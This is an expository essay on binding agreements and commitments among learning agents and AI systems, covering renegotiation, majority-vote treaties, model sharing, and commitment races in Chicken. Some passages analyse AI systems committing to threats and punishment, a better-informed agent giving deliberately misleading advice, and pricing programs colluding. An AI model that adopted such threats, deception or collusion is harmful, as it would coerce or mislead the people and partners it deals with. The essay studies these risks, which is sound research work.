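Suppose an agreement is worth 10 per period in total. The states expect to get 5 each, but the true division is either 8 and 2 or 2 and 8, with equal probability. If each state values an amount x at √x, it is risk-averse and values this gamble the same as a certain 4.5. After one period, both know the true division and can correct it to 5 each. Each would therefore give up as much as 0.5 to be able to renegotiate. If they cared only about the average amount, renegotiating would have no value to them, because it moves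 gains from one state to the other without adding any.

Koremenos predicts that states will prefer limited terms when they are more uncertain about how an agreement will divide the gains. She predicts that they will be less inclined to limit the term when other events obscure the agreement's effects, because they would then learn little before renegotiating. The same should hold for learning agents. If rewards vary a lot from round to round, a short term may end before an agent can tell whether the agreement was good for it.

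Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970 for a limited period, with review conferences every few years. An early fear that it would hinder European integration proved groundless. Onderco writes in *Networked Nonproliferation* that the question of extending the treaty indefinitely came up in the mid-1990s partly because of the treaty's own terms. The parties then made it permanent. This fits her model, but one treaty can't show that learning was the reason.

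Koremenos also argues that states rarely break agreements partly because they choose terms they won't need to break. A low rate of breaches is therefore weak evidence that an agreement tightly constrains the parties, because they may have allowed themselves enough flexibility to comply.

### How flexibility can undo an agreement

Some agreements are valuable only because the parties can't change them. In Conitzer's game, the row player binds itself to D so that the column player switches to R. Once the column player has switched, the row player would earn 1 more by playing U. If the exit fee is less than 1, a column player that knows this will not switch, so in a single round the fee must be above 1 for the commitment to work. A fee can sometimes deter an agent from leaving for a one-round gain but still let it leave after a lasting change, because a lasting change can justify paying a higher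 fee.

Renegotiation by mutual consent can cause the same problem. Firms can influence their rivals by using debt to commit themselves to producing aggressively. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) shows that this commitment may fail if the borrower and lender have the same information and can later agree to rewrite the debt. When one knows more than the other, the commitment generally holds, and some debt contracts keep their value even though the parties are free to renegotiate them. The language-model sellers in Yao and colleagues' experiment likewise invested only when the buyer could not reopen the price.

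van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026), in *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, examine flexibility in groups that decide by consensus, where a proposal passes unless somebody vetoes it. In their simplest model, two members take turns to make proposals. A proposal with demand x gives the proposer x and costs the other member x. A veto costs the member that casts it c.

In a single round, the responder accepts any demand up to c. It will accept more if a veto would end meaningful cooperation for good, because it gets to make the next proposal. If a demand of x is accepted every round, the responder's total loss is x − δx + δ²x − … = x/(1 + δ), where δ is the weight on the next round. It will therefore accept demands up to c(1 + δ), which is 0.9 when c = 0.5 and δ = 0.8.

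But the threat works only if the members would carry it out. After a veto, both are supposed to make only empty proposals, which earn them 0. If they can propose anything, a proposer can demand 0.5 instead. The responder will accept, since it would lose just as much by vetoing and the future is the same either way. The proposer therefore does better by demanding 0.5 than by carrying out the punishment. Once both members know this, the threat can no longer support a demand of 0.9. The threat would still work if the rules allowed only two proposals, the original demand and the empty one.

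The members still reach agreement in the flexible version, at demands of 0.5. They lose nothing as a group, because in this model a demand only moves payoff from one member to the other. They would lose as a group if a more demanding agreement also created value, as a stricter limit on pollution might.

### Agreement that hides untested rules

van Elteren and Kleshnina also trained pairs of learning agents to make, accept and veto proposals. They then checked whether either agent could gain by departing from its own rule, first in the situations that the pair's rules lead to and then in all situations. In one setting where relationships tended to last, the agents agreed in 95.1% of the final rounds, and 88.9% of pairs passed the first check. Only 0.3% passed the second.

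Most of the faults concerned punishment, revised proposals and responses to offers that the pair rarely made. The agents spent 0.1% of their final training rounds in punishment, so they had little chance to learn what to do there. When van Elteren and Kleshnina restarted the trained pairs in a dispute, 28.1% of agents changed their punishment rules within 2,000 rounds, compared with fewer than 0.1% of agents that continued without a dispute. Afterwards, though, proposals passed with one agent standing aside equally often in both groups. These agents were free to veto at any time, so the result doesn't measure the effect of binding them. It does suggest that a long record of agreement is weak evidence of how learners will behave in a dispute.

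The size of the gap depended on how training began. When the agents started with high estimates for all their actions, which encourages them to try more options, they agreed in 76.6% of rounds, and between 38 and 39% of pairs passed the full check.

### What gets through when everyone must agree

Renegotiation that requires everyone's consent also makes some changes easier than others. Van Elteren and Kleshnina studied working papers submitted since 1991 to the annual meetings of the Antarctic Treaty countries, where any country entitled to decide can block a measure. They found that 80% of the 276 proposals to revise an existing arrangement led to a measure adopted at the same meeting, compared with 38% of the 90 proposals for a new arrangement.

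Part of this gap reflects differences between the proposals. Adjusting for the period, the type of site and the route through the agenda reduces it from 42 to 28 percentage points. The gap also narrows over time. Among new proposals with enough follow-up, 83% led to a measure within two meetings, compared with 97% of revisions. The adjusted gap is then 10 points, and it could be zero if the papers were coded differently. The evidence that new proposals are delayed is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they fail more often in the end.

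The two kinds of proposal can have different outcomes, as they did for emperor penguins. In 2022, special protection for the species failed because a single member of the treaty's environmental committee did not support it. In 2025, China co-proposed a revised management plan for one penguin colony while still opposing protection for the species as a whole, and the revised plan passed. Revisions usually require less of countries, and if one fails, the old plan can stay in force. Many revisions also come from scheduled reviews, and countries can revise only what they have already agreed on.

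This suggests that, for learning agents, a renegotiation clause that requires unanimity will handle small corrections better than it handles changes that call for something new. In the opening example, an agent that still earned 3 per round after the change could veto new terms while its partner earned 1. An exit fee avoids this problem because the partner can leave without anyone's consent.

### Comparing bound and free learners

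None of these experiments compares the same learners with and without an agreement after conditions change. Altmann and colleagues changed the rewards but did not bind the agents to an agreement. Das and colleagues switched agents from a fixed rule to learning but kept the payoffs the same. Ivanov and colleagues found large gains from longer commitments in games whose rules never changed.

Researchers could test this directly by training identical pairs of agents, then binding some for a fixed number of rounds, giving others an exit fee or a short term, and leaving the rest free. The payoffs would then change unpredictably. Telling some of the bound agents about the change would show how much of the loss comes from not noticing it and how much comes from an outdated fallback policy.

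Which payoffs change would also matter. If the agreed actions start to yield less, a bound agent sees its rewards fall and can use an exit option. If a forbidden action starts to yield more, the agent's rewards stay the same, as with the bound row player in Conitzer's game, so it sees no reason to pay even a small fee to leave. A short term should help in both cases if the agent tries other actions before it signs again.

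## How a weaker agent can use what others know

A weaker agent, meaning one that knows less, loses little when an agreement overrides its judgement, and it can gain a lot if the agreement replaces that judgement with a better one. The 68% gain for the needier player in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* is not an example of this, because that player lacked bargaining power, not information.

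A weaker agent can follow a joint plan drawn up by better-informed partners, hand its decisions to a mediator that learns from everyone's experience, or agree with others to share policies or advice. Only some of these arrangements are binding. The simplest joint plan is a vote.

### A treaty to follow the majority

Suppose three agents repeatedly choose between two actions, one of which is right for all of them. One agent picks the right action 60% of the time and the other two 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A treaty binds all three to take the action most of them favour. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384, and exactly two are right with probability 0.256 + 0.096 + 0.096 = 0.448, so the majority is right 83.2% of the time. The treaty raises the weakest agent's accuracy by 23.2 percentage points and that of the other two by 3.2 each.

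If the agents are instead right 60%, 60% and 90% of the time, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. The two weak agents gain 19.2 percentage points each, but the strongest loses 10.8.

To decide whether to sign, a strong agent only needs to consider the cases in which the other two agree against it. Suppose it is right with probability p₁ and the others with probabilities p₂ and p₃. The treaty corrects its mistake with probability (1 − p₁)p₂p₃ and overrules its correct choice with probability p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃). It gains by signing if

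p₁/(1 − p₁) < p₂/(1 − p₂) × p₃/(1 − p₃)

Each fraction gives the odds that an agent is right. An agent that is right 80% of the time has odds of 4. Its partners' odds multiply to 1.5 × 4 = 6, which is higher, so it signs. An agent that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9. If it has two weak partners, their odds multiply to only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so it does not sign. With those two partners, an agent should sign only if it is right less than about 69% of the time.

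The weak agents could pay the strongest one to accept majority rule, since they gain 38.4 points in total and the strongest loses only 10.8. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) describes an upfront payment of this kind for agents that would lose by joining a shared model. But a more accurate voting rule would increase the total gain. According to *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, the most accurate rule for independent voters is to weight each vote by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, if both options are equally likely to be right beforehand. That gives 0.41 to each weak agent and 2.20 to the strongest, so the strongest agent's vote always decides the outcome and all three are right 90% of the time. The weak agents now gain 30 points each. The strongest neither gains nor loses, so it still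 needs some other reason to sign.

In larger groups, even the strongest members can gain from the others' votes. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) compares voting rules for a group in which two members are right 90% of the time and the rest 60%. With three weak members, a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong member alone. If a strong member's vote counts three times as much as a weak member's, the group is right 92.7% of the time, because the weak members decide only when the strong ones disagree.

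The agents can get all of these gains without a treaty if they can see each other's honest votes before acting. In the group with accuracies of 60%, 80% and 80%, each agent does better by switching whenever the other two disagree with it, so they all follow the majority voluntarily. In the group with 60%, 60% and 90%, the weak agents would copy the strongest, and all three would be right 90% of the time, compared with 79.2% under a binding majority rule.

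### Errors that overlap

Agents that learned from similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so a majority vote among them is less useful. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) combined the answers of nine small language models to 1,560 questions. The best model was right 75.0% of the time, but a simple majority vote was right only 63.0%. The models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

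Rozza and colleagues then estimated each model's reliability from its pattern of agreement with the others, without using the correct answers, and weighted the votes accordingly. They also counted how often each model gave each answer over several attempts, instead of only its top choice. This raised the accuracy to 76.9%. Most of the advantage over the best model came from school mathematics problems, where one of the weakest models overall was the most accurate. A strong agent may therefore be able to learn from a partner that performs poorly on average.

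Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, tested when a stronger model gains by sharing its vote with a weaker one. Let r be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, and d the share that only the stronger one gets right. Then

d = r + (the difference in their accuracy)

The vote therefore puts more correct answers at risk than it can rescue. In Ali's main test, the weaker model had 40% of the vote. On average, the vote rescued 34% of the answers that only the weaker model had right and lost 17% of those that only the stronger one had right. At these rates, the stronger model gains only if r is at least about as large as the difference in accuracy.

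Ali tried all 45 pairs of ten models. The stronger model gained from pairing in 20 pairs on a large set of graduate-level questions, in 11 on a smaller set and in only 7 on digital forensics tasks. On the forensics tasks, the best two models scored 31.1% and 22.4% alone. With equal votes they scored 30.6%, so the weaker one gained 8.2 points and the stronger one lost 0.5. When the weaker model's vote counted between a twelfth and a sixth as much as the stronger one's, the pair scored 32.7%, though that gain came from only two questions.

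In both studies, a program combined the models' answers. The models could not influence how it did this, and they did not learn from the result. The studies do not test agreements, but they indicate when a strong agent would have reason to sign one.

### Supplying a model or having to use it

Agents can share what they have learned from their data instead of voting on each decision. In federated learning, participants train models on their own data and combine them without exchanging the data. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) asked in *Model-sharing Games* who would join voluntarily. In one of their examples, three agents each estimate their own average from noisy observations, and the true averages differ somewhat. Two agents have 5 observations and the third has 25. The table shows their expected squared errors.

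| Who combines models | Agents with 5 observations | Agent with 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 each | 0.40 |
| The two with 5 | 1.5 each | 0.40 |
| One with 5 and the one with 25 | 1.72 for the one that joins, 2 for the other | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 each | 0.41 |

The agent with 25 observations does slightly worse when all three agents use a common model, so it stays out. Surprisingly, the two weaker agents also do best without it. Its data would dominate the common model, and those data describe its circumstances better than those of the weaker agents.

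The results change if each agent can mix the common model with its own in any proportion it chooses. With three agents that have 30 observations each and one that has 300, mixing reduces the weaker agents' errors from 0.333 when working alone to 0.280, and the stronger agent's error from 0.0333 to 0.0326. A strong agent may therefore join an agreement to supply a model even if it would refuse one that required it to use the common model.

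Weaker members of a willing group do relatively well even when everyone has to use the common model. *Models of fairness in federated learning* (2021) proves that if all members prefer the group to working alone, a smaller member's error is at most proportionally higher. For example, a member with a fifth as much data as another has at most five times the error. In the table, an agent with a fifth as much data as the strong agent has five times its error when both work alone, and 4.4 times when they combine their models.

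### One policy for several agents

A mediator can learn from the experience of every agent that signs over its decisions, but the agents that Ivanov and colleagues tested did not differ in knowledge. A much older study, Tan's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993), comes closer to testing how a weaker agent can use what others know. It simulated hunters that learned to catch randomly moving prey on a grid. In one version, only one hunter kept a policy. The other sent that hunter what it saw, carried out the action it got back and reported the reward. The policy learned from both hunters' experience, and the pair learned much faster than two independent hunters.

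The hunter without a policy has to do as it is told, so this is the closest thing to a binding agreement in these experiments. Tan also tested hunters that kept their own policies. Some pairs averaged their policies at intervals, and in others each hunter replayed the record of its partner's successful hunts. Both kinds of pairs also learned faster than independent hunters, and Tan found no conclusive evidence that any of the three methods was better than the others. Giving up control apparently had no benefit beyond that of sharing experience. None of the three methods improved the hunters' final performance, so a weaker agent would have learned faster but not ended up with a better policy.

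Novices learned fastest when they replayed the hunts of an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey. Sharing observations had mixed results. A scout with a wide view helped a hunter, but short-sighted hunters that reported to each other learned more slowly than those that didn't. When catching the prey took two hunters, those that could see each other learned slowly at first, because they had more situations to learn about, but eventually did much better than independent ones.

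### Taking advice

An agent can also ask for advice without having to follow it. Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to teach each other while both were still learning a task. Each agent learns when to ask for advice, and its partner learns whether to reply and which action to suggest. The student can alter the suggestion before acting. The teacher earns a reward when the advice improves the student's estimates.

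In three coordination games, this method reached final scores of 4.52, 0.77 and 0.68, compared with 2.75, 0.56 and 0.42 for learning without advice. Too much advice did harm. An older method called Early Advising scored only 0.45, 0 and 0, although its teachers were already experts. Advice also failed when it didn't fit the student. Omidshafiei and colleagues rotated one agent's controls, so the command that moved its partner up moved that agent left. Teachers that suggested the commands they would use themselves then sent their students to places with no reward.

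In *Trust-Based Social Learning for Communication (TSLEC) Protocol Evolution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weinberg, 2025), four agents negotiate over items such as books and hats and teach each other successful strategies. Each agent keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent. A learner's trust in another agent rises by 0.1 after an episode in which that agent earned more than the learner's recent average, and otherwise falls by 0.05. Once its trust in some agent exceeds 0.7, the learner usually copies the strategy of the agent it trusts most instead of following its own estimates. This resembles handing over control, but it isn't binding, because the learner's trust can fall again.

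With teaching, the agents took 52.3 episodes to get close to their final performance, compared with 68.7 without it. Their final reward was only slightly higher, at 12.8 instead of 12.3. The trust rule is lenient, because trust grows, on average, in any agent that beats the learner's recent average more than a third of the time. The agents also value the items differently, so one may earn more simply because it values them more highly. Weinberg reports averages across agents, so it is unclear whether the least knowledgeable ones gained the most.

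### Delegation between unlike agents

A weaker agent could pass on the tasks it can't do. *History Matters* (Lu, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) studied delegation among three language models of different strength and cost on school mathematics problems. A coordinator learned whether the strongest model should answer a problem or pass it down a chain to the cheaper ones. This system reached 98.2% accuracy at about half the cost of using the strongest model alone, which reached 97.1%. By the end of training, the coordinator mostly used the middle model and hardly ever the weakest.

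The coordinator could try each problem up to three times. The program had stored every model's answers in advance, so asking the same model again would presumably give the same answer. The coordinator could ask a different model instead, which may explain its higher accuracy. Accuracy fell to 96.1% when the models could pass problems to each other freely and several could answer at once.

Delegation was binding in that a model had to answer any problem that reached it through the chain. But the models had no interests of their own and did not learn. The comparison also shows only what a group saves by giving easy work to weaker members, so it doesn't measure how much a weaker member gains from a stronger one.

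### When the agreement ends

A follower can do well for a long time without learning why. Suppose that in each round one of two slot machines pays 10 coins and the other pays nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one that pays. A leader can tell which machine will pay, but the follower can't. An agreement binds the follower to pull the machine that the leader names, so the follower earns 10 coins every round. Because it only pulls a machine that is about to pay, its estimates for both machines rise to 10. When the agreement ends, it expects 10 from either machine but gets 5 on average. It might refuse to renew the agreement for a fee of 1 coin per round, although the leader's knowledge is worth 5 coins per round.

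The outcome is different if the follower can see what the leader's choice depends on. If a light marks the machine that will pay, and the follower keeps separate estimates for each position of the light, it learns to pull the lit machine by following the leader. Without a light, the follower could choose for itself in one round out of ten and keep a separate record of those rounds. This would cost it an average of 0.5 coins per round, and it would learn that its own choices earn only 5 coins.

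Omidshafiei and colleagues observed this kind of dependence. When they rewarded teachers according to how much reward their students earned, the teachers learned to suggest the best action every time. The students earned more while the advice lasted but performed poorly alone, because the teachers had never suggested the less rewarding actions that students needed to try in order to learn. The reward a weaker agent earns during an agreement is therefore a poor measure of what it has learned.

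Agents can also become dependent on a particular partner. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) studied pairs of pricing programs that had learned to keep prices high without any agreement. When the experimenters switched off learning and gave the programs new partners trained in the same way, a measure of their collusion fell by 80%, from 0.669 to 0.134. An earlier version of this test left learning on, and profits also fell sharply but then partly recovered. A follower that keeps learning after an agreement ends may also recover, though it will do worse while it makes up for the practice it missed.

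### Shared mistakes and unequal gains

When every agent copies the best-informed one, they all make the same errors. In the group with accuracies of 60%, 60% and 90%, all three agents are wrong in 1.6% of cases if they act separately. If they all follow the strongest, all three are wrong in 10% of cases. Their average accuracy rises from 70% to 90%, but a group that needs only one member to succeed would be worse off.

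Copying also makes it harder for a group to discover something better. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) models a population in which agents with higher rewards are more likely to pass on their policies. The model adds small random changes to the policies because the population needs some diversity to adapt. An agreement that binds everyone to the leader's policy would likewise need an exception for agents that try something else.

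If the better-informed agent decides what it receives for its help, it may also keep most of the benefit, like any proposer that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It can also exploit the follower by giving bad advice. Suppose the follower is right 60% of the time alone and 90% of the time with an honest leader. If the leader deliberately names the wrong action in a share m of cases, the follower is right with probability 0.9 − 0.8m. The leader could therefore mislead the follower in up to 37.5% of cases before the follower would do better alone. A clause requiring honest advice would be hard to enforce, because the follower knows too little to check the advice.

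### Binding the follower or the leader

The evidence that sharing knowledge helps agents learn faster is fairly consistent, though it comes from small simulations. There is much less evidence that binding a weaker agent helps it. None of these experiments compares a weaker learner that has to follow a better-informed partner with one that gets the same information and can ignore it. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues compared binding and non-binding agreements, but only for promises of effort. The closest comparison for knowledge comes from Tan's hunters, where the hunter that had to obey had no clear advantage. Binding could still help a learner that would otherwise dismiss good advice because its own estimates are poor, but this is a conjecture.

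The case for binding is stronger for the agents that supply the knowledge. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) shows that if every agent automatically receives a model trained on everyone's data, only the agent with the lowest costs collects any, and it collects no more than it would have for itself. Sometimes nobody collects anything. For example, if an observation costs 3 to collect and is worth 2 to each of three agents, no agent will collect one alone. If an agreement binds each of them to collect one and share it, each bears a cost of 3 and gets observations worth 6 to it.

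Lu and colleagues tested an obligation to help in a separate experiment. Two learning agents took turns being able to help each other. Helping lowered the helper's reward by 1 and raised its partner's by 100. Without payments, both learned never to help and earned 0. In another version, an agent could pay its partner one unit of virtual money, and the partner then had to help. Both agents learned to pay each time, and each earned 990 over 20 steps. The two agents were equally well informed, so the experiment tested willingness to help rather than knowledge. No version let an agent take the money and refuse to help, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the obligation from that of the payment.

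## Committing before the facts are known

An agent that waits to learn more before it signs can choose better terms, but another agent may commit first. In Conitzer's game, the row player gained by committing before the column player chose. When either side could gain this way, each has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little, and the two commitments may conflict.

### The race to commit

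In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Kokotajlo illustrates the danger with Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other. Each can swerve or dare, which means driving straight on. The payoffs might be:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) |
| Driver 1 dares | (0, −1) | (−10, −10) |

A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to choose between −1 and −10.

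Kokotajlo's argument concerns agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions, not how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, unless it worries about its reputation. It also makes threats when it expects others to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the others do. An agent can only give in to commitments it has learned about, so the order that matters is what each agent knows when it commits, not clock time. Learning about the others before committing is thus a disadvantage. This gives each agent a reason to commit in ignorance, even though two drivers in a game of Chicken will crash if both commit to driving straight.

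Suppose a commitment takes a moment to become visible, and the other driver has already made one with probability p. Committing to dare then earns −10p on average, because the other driver swerves unless they have committed too. Waiting earns −p − 0.5(1 − p), if two drivers who haven't committed both swerve. Committing is better when p is below 1/19, or about 5%. If both drivers estimate p at 1%, they both commit and crash. A driver who commits early is likely to make this mistake because they have had little chance to learn what the other will do.

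Commitments can also clash because agents disagree about what is fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they can share 10 coins, but system 2 has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 6.67 to system 1 and 3.33 to system 2. If each has adopted the rule that favours it, system 1 demands 6.67 coins and system 2 demands 5, which is more than the 10 available, and each is bound to punish the other.

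Kokotajlo argues that even a sensible agent may not foresee this problem and choose a better commitment, because thinking it through takes time and the advantage of being early pushes agents to commit before they have done so. Each agent does better by committing sooner, even though they would do better as a group if they all learned more first. Kokotajlo holds these claims only weakly and isn't certain the problem is a big one.

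### Why being early may not pay

A commitment changes other agents' behaviour only if they believe it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that AI systems may take a long time to become able to make believable commitments. Advanced AI systems could be as hard to read as human brains, so early ones might be poor at making credible commitments even if very capable in other ways. They might later redesign themselves to be easier to check, and by then they would know more about each other. Checking a threat also takes work from its target, who can refuse to check it.

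The exception is a simple automatic device, such as a control system that launches missiles when its sensors detect an attack. Other agents can understand it easily, but it can't respond to anything its designers didn't foresee. For example, unusual weather has brought nuclear systems close to mistaken launches. So the commitments that are quickest to make credible may be the worst at using new knowledge.

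Slow verification can also make clashes more likely. In an example from *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in 60% before either learns of the other's demand.

Agents can also refuse to reward early commitments. Suppose two agents can share 10 coins if they agree, and one has bound itself to demand 6. If the other thinks 5 is fair, it can accept with a probability just under 5/6. The first agent then gets slightly less than 5 coins on average, so it would have done better to ask for 5. The same policy makes disagreements about fairness less damaging. In the earlier example, system 2 would accept the demand for 6.67 coins just under 75% of the time, so the two would lose about a quarter of their deals but avoid a war.

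Replying to a proposal of this kind, DiGiovanni argues that it deters only agents that expect it. Another agent may already have committed because it expected a softer response, and it must then carry out its commitment even though it gains nothing. Not looking at the other side's commitments has a similar weakness. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that agents (here, artificial superintelligences, or ASIs) avoid modelling each other until they have committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped that the proposed solution could prevent disaster when demands overlap slightly.

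### Shifting weight towards the better predictor

Agents that must commit early can choose terms that depend on what they observe later. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies two parties with different beliefs who share a machine that acts for both. The parties want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, where each party judges by its own beliefs.

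In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. An even split gives each 20. They could instead in effect bet on the color, with the robot giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each would then expect 0.9 × 30 = 27.

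A robot that gives fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's interests can't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). These scores don't depend on the colour, so it can only affect the decision by breaking ties, and no tie-breaking rule gives both of them 27.

Under a Pareto-optimal policy, the weights have to change with the evidence. If the parties start with weights w₁ and w₂, then after observations o the robot chooses the action that maximises

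w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁ + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂

P₁(o) is the probability that party 1's original beliefs gave to those observations, given what the robot had done. E₁ is the payoff party 1 would expect from the action, judging by its own beliefs and everything the robot has observed. P₂(o) and E₂ are the same for party 2. Party 1's share of the total weight is therefore

w₁P₁(o) / (w₁P₁(o) + w₂P₂(o))

This has the same form as Bayes' rule for updating beliefs, but it also determines whose interests count for more, so the party that predicted better gets more of what it wants.

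Suppose two parties start with equal weights. Party 1 thinks an event has a 0.9 chance of occurring each time, party 2 thinks the chance is 0.5, and the event occurs three times in a row. Party 1 gave this a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 and party 2 gave it 0.5³ = 0.125. Party 1's weight is now 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or about 0.85, and party 2's is about 0.15. If the event then fails to occur once, the weights move to about 0.54 and 0.46, because party 1 gave that a 0.1 chance and party 2 gave it 0.5.

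Learning improves only party 2's later predictions. If it starts at 0.5 and raises its estimate to 2/3 after one occurrence and 3/4 after two, it gives the three events a probability of ½ × ⅔ × ¾ = 0.25, and the weights are 74 to 26. If it then reaches 0.9, matching party 1's predictions, the weights stop changing, but party 2 doesn't regain what it has lost. Such terms are therefore risky for an agent that knows less, because it signs trusting its own predictions and loses weight when its partner's turn out to be better.

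### Would the loser keep the agreement?

Once Alice and Bob have seen the cake, one of them is about to get nothing. Critch and Russell suggest that open bets could make contracts more attractive if the parties are still willing to uphold them after they know who has won.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) looked at how this would seem to the loser. They used a grid on which a program moves towards one of two goals. Party 1 wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Party 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the grid is slippery and a fifth of moves fail.

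On a grid where every move succeeded, the program first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Party 1 had been certain that every move would succeed, while party 2's beliefs gave eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or 17%, so the odds had shifted about sixfold towards party 1. On a slippery grid, the first failed move reduced party 1's weight to zero, because a party loses all its influence when something it considered impossible happens.

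Desai and colleagues then simulated the reward the losing party would expect at each step, given its own beliefs. Party 2's expected reward stayed high until the program turned, then fell sharply. Party 1 knew it had lost as soon as the first move failed. At that point, a party that is free to leave will be tempted to do so, and if both sides foresee this, the bet is worth little to either. An exit fee would have to exceed what the loser could gain by leaving, which is 20 in the cake example if leaving leads to an even split. The parties could also set a minimum weight for each side, which would reduce what each expects to gain from the bet but give the loser more reason to stay.

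The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Alice and Bob took each other's confidence as evidence and both moved to 50%, the bet would be worth 15 to each, less than an even split would give them. Parties with the same beliefs always have the same P(o), so their weights never change.

### Leaving room for what nobody thought of

The formula for the weights requires each party to have assigned a probability to whatever happens. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what a committed agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered.

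An updateless agent chooses the plan that looks best from its starting point and carries it out even when later observations show that another action would now give it a better result. Suppose Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that foresees how she will respond to each move and then moves first. If she plans to dare no matter what the predictor does, it swerves and she gets 0. If she plans to swerve when it dares, it dares and she gets −1. She therefore commits to always daring.

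Alice hasn't considered that the predictor might be "crazy" and dare no matter what she plans. If this has probability p, always daring earns her −10p on average, while swerving when the predictor dares earns −1. Her commitment is therefore a mistake if p is above 1/10.

Suppose Alice sees the predictor dare, and only then thinks of this possibility. A closed-minded agent ignores it and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what probability it should have given the possibility at the start, and follows the plan that would have been best then. If Alice settles on a probability of ½, she swerves, since that plan earns −1 and always daring earns −5 on average. If she settles on 1/20, she dares and crashes. An agent with no commitment would swerve in both cases, because by then the predictor has already dared.

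A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open mind. If it knows that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, it dares in order to make her think of them, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues accept this loss because Alice would have chosen the same plan if she had known about crazy predictors from the start. They also describe an agent that refuses to revise its plan when the revision would make it exploitable. In this game, that agent always dares, so it crashes into every crazy predictor.

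In an online discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, one reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in Chicken, because the other driver may commit in the meantime. The reader suggested that Alice could instead reserve some probability from the start for possibilities she hasn't thought of. Macé and colleagues replied that this might prevent some bad commitments, but that she would still have to decide what to do when a specific possibility occurred to her. Philosophers disagree about whether standard probability theory can handle such cases; de Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that it can.

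Kokotajlo objected in the same discussion that the race would start again, because agents could rush to do strange things to change what others consider possible. For example, an agent could threaten Alice so that she takes such threats into account and gives in. Macé and colleagues answered that this only gives others a reason to make her aware of things she would have wanted to know anyway. But whether she should give in depends on the probability she assigns afterwards. In Chicken, a normal predictor profits from daring whenever that probability is above 1/10, and Macé and colleagues leave open how she should choose it.

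### Making a clash cheaper

Agents can also agree in advance on what happens if their demands clash. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) consider players who send representatives to play a game for them. By default, each player tells its representative to play as well as it can. A safe Pareto improvement is a joint change to these instructions that leaves no player worse off than under the default, however the representatives would have played. The players don't have to estimate how likely a clash is or agree on what is fair.

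For example, the drivers in Chicken could fit an emergency brake that reduces each driver's loss in a crash from 10 to 2, and tell their representatives to keep playing as if the loss were still 10. If both representatives dare, each driver loses 2 instead of 10, and in every other case the payoffs are the same as without the brake.

The brake could do harm without the instruction. Suppose the representatives play the equilibrium in which both dare at random with the same probability:

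| | How often each dares | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| No brake | 1 in 19 | −0.526 |
| Brake, and the representatives play as if a crash cost 2 | 1 in 3 | −0.667 |
| Brake, and the representatives play as if a crash cost 10 | 1 in 19 | −0.504 |

A cheaper crash tempts the representatives to dare more often, and in this game that costs the players more than the brake saves.

The guarantee therefore depends on how the representatives respond to their new instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an action that is always worse than another, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions. Under some such assumptions, finding a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all large games.

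The players must also be able to trust each other's instructions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study several kinds of commitment that could make this possible. In one, the players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default and commit to an action that depends on what they reveal. Two drivers could then agree to use the brake only if both reveal that they would have dared.

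### Keeping demands from rising

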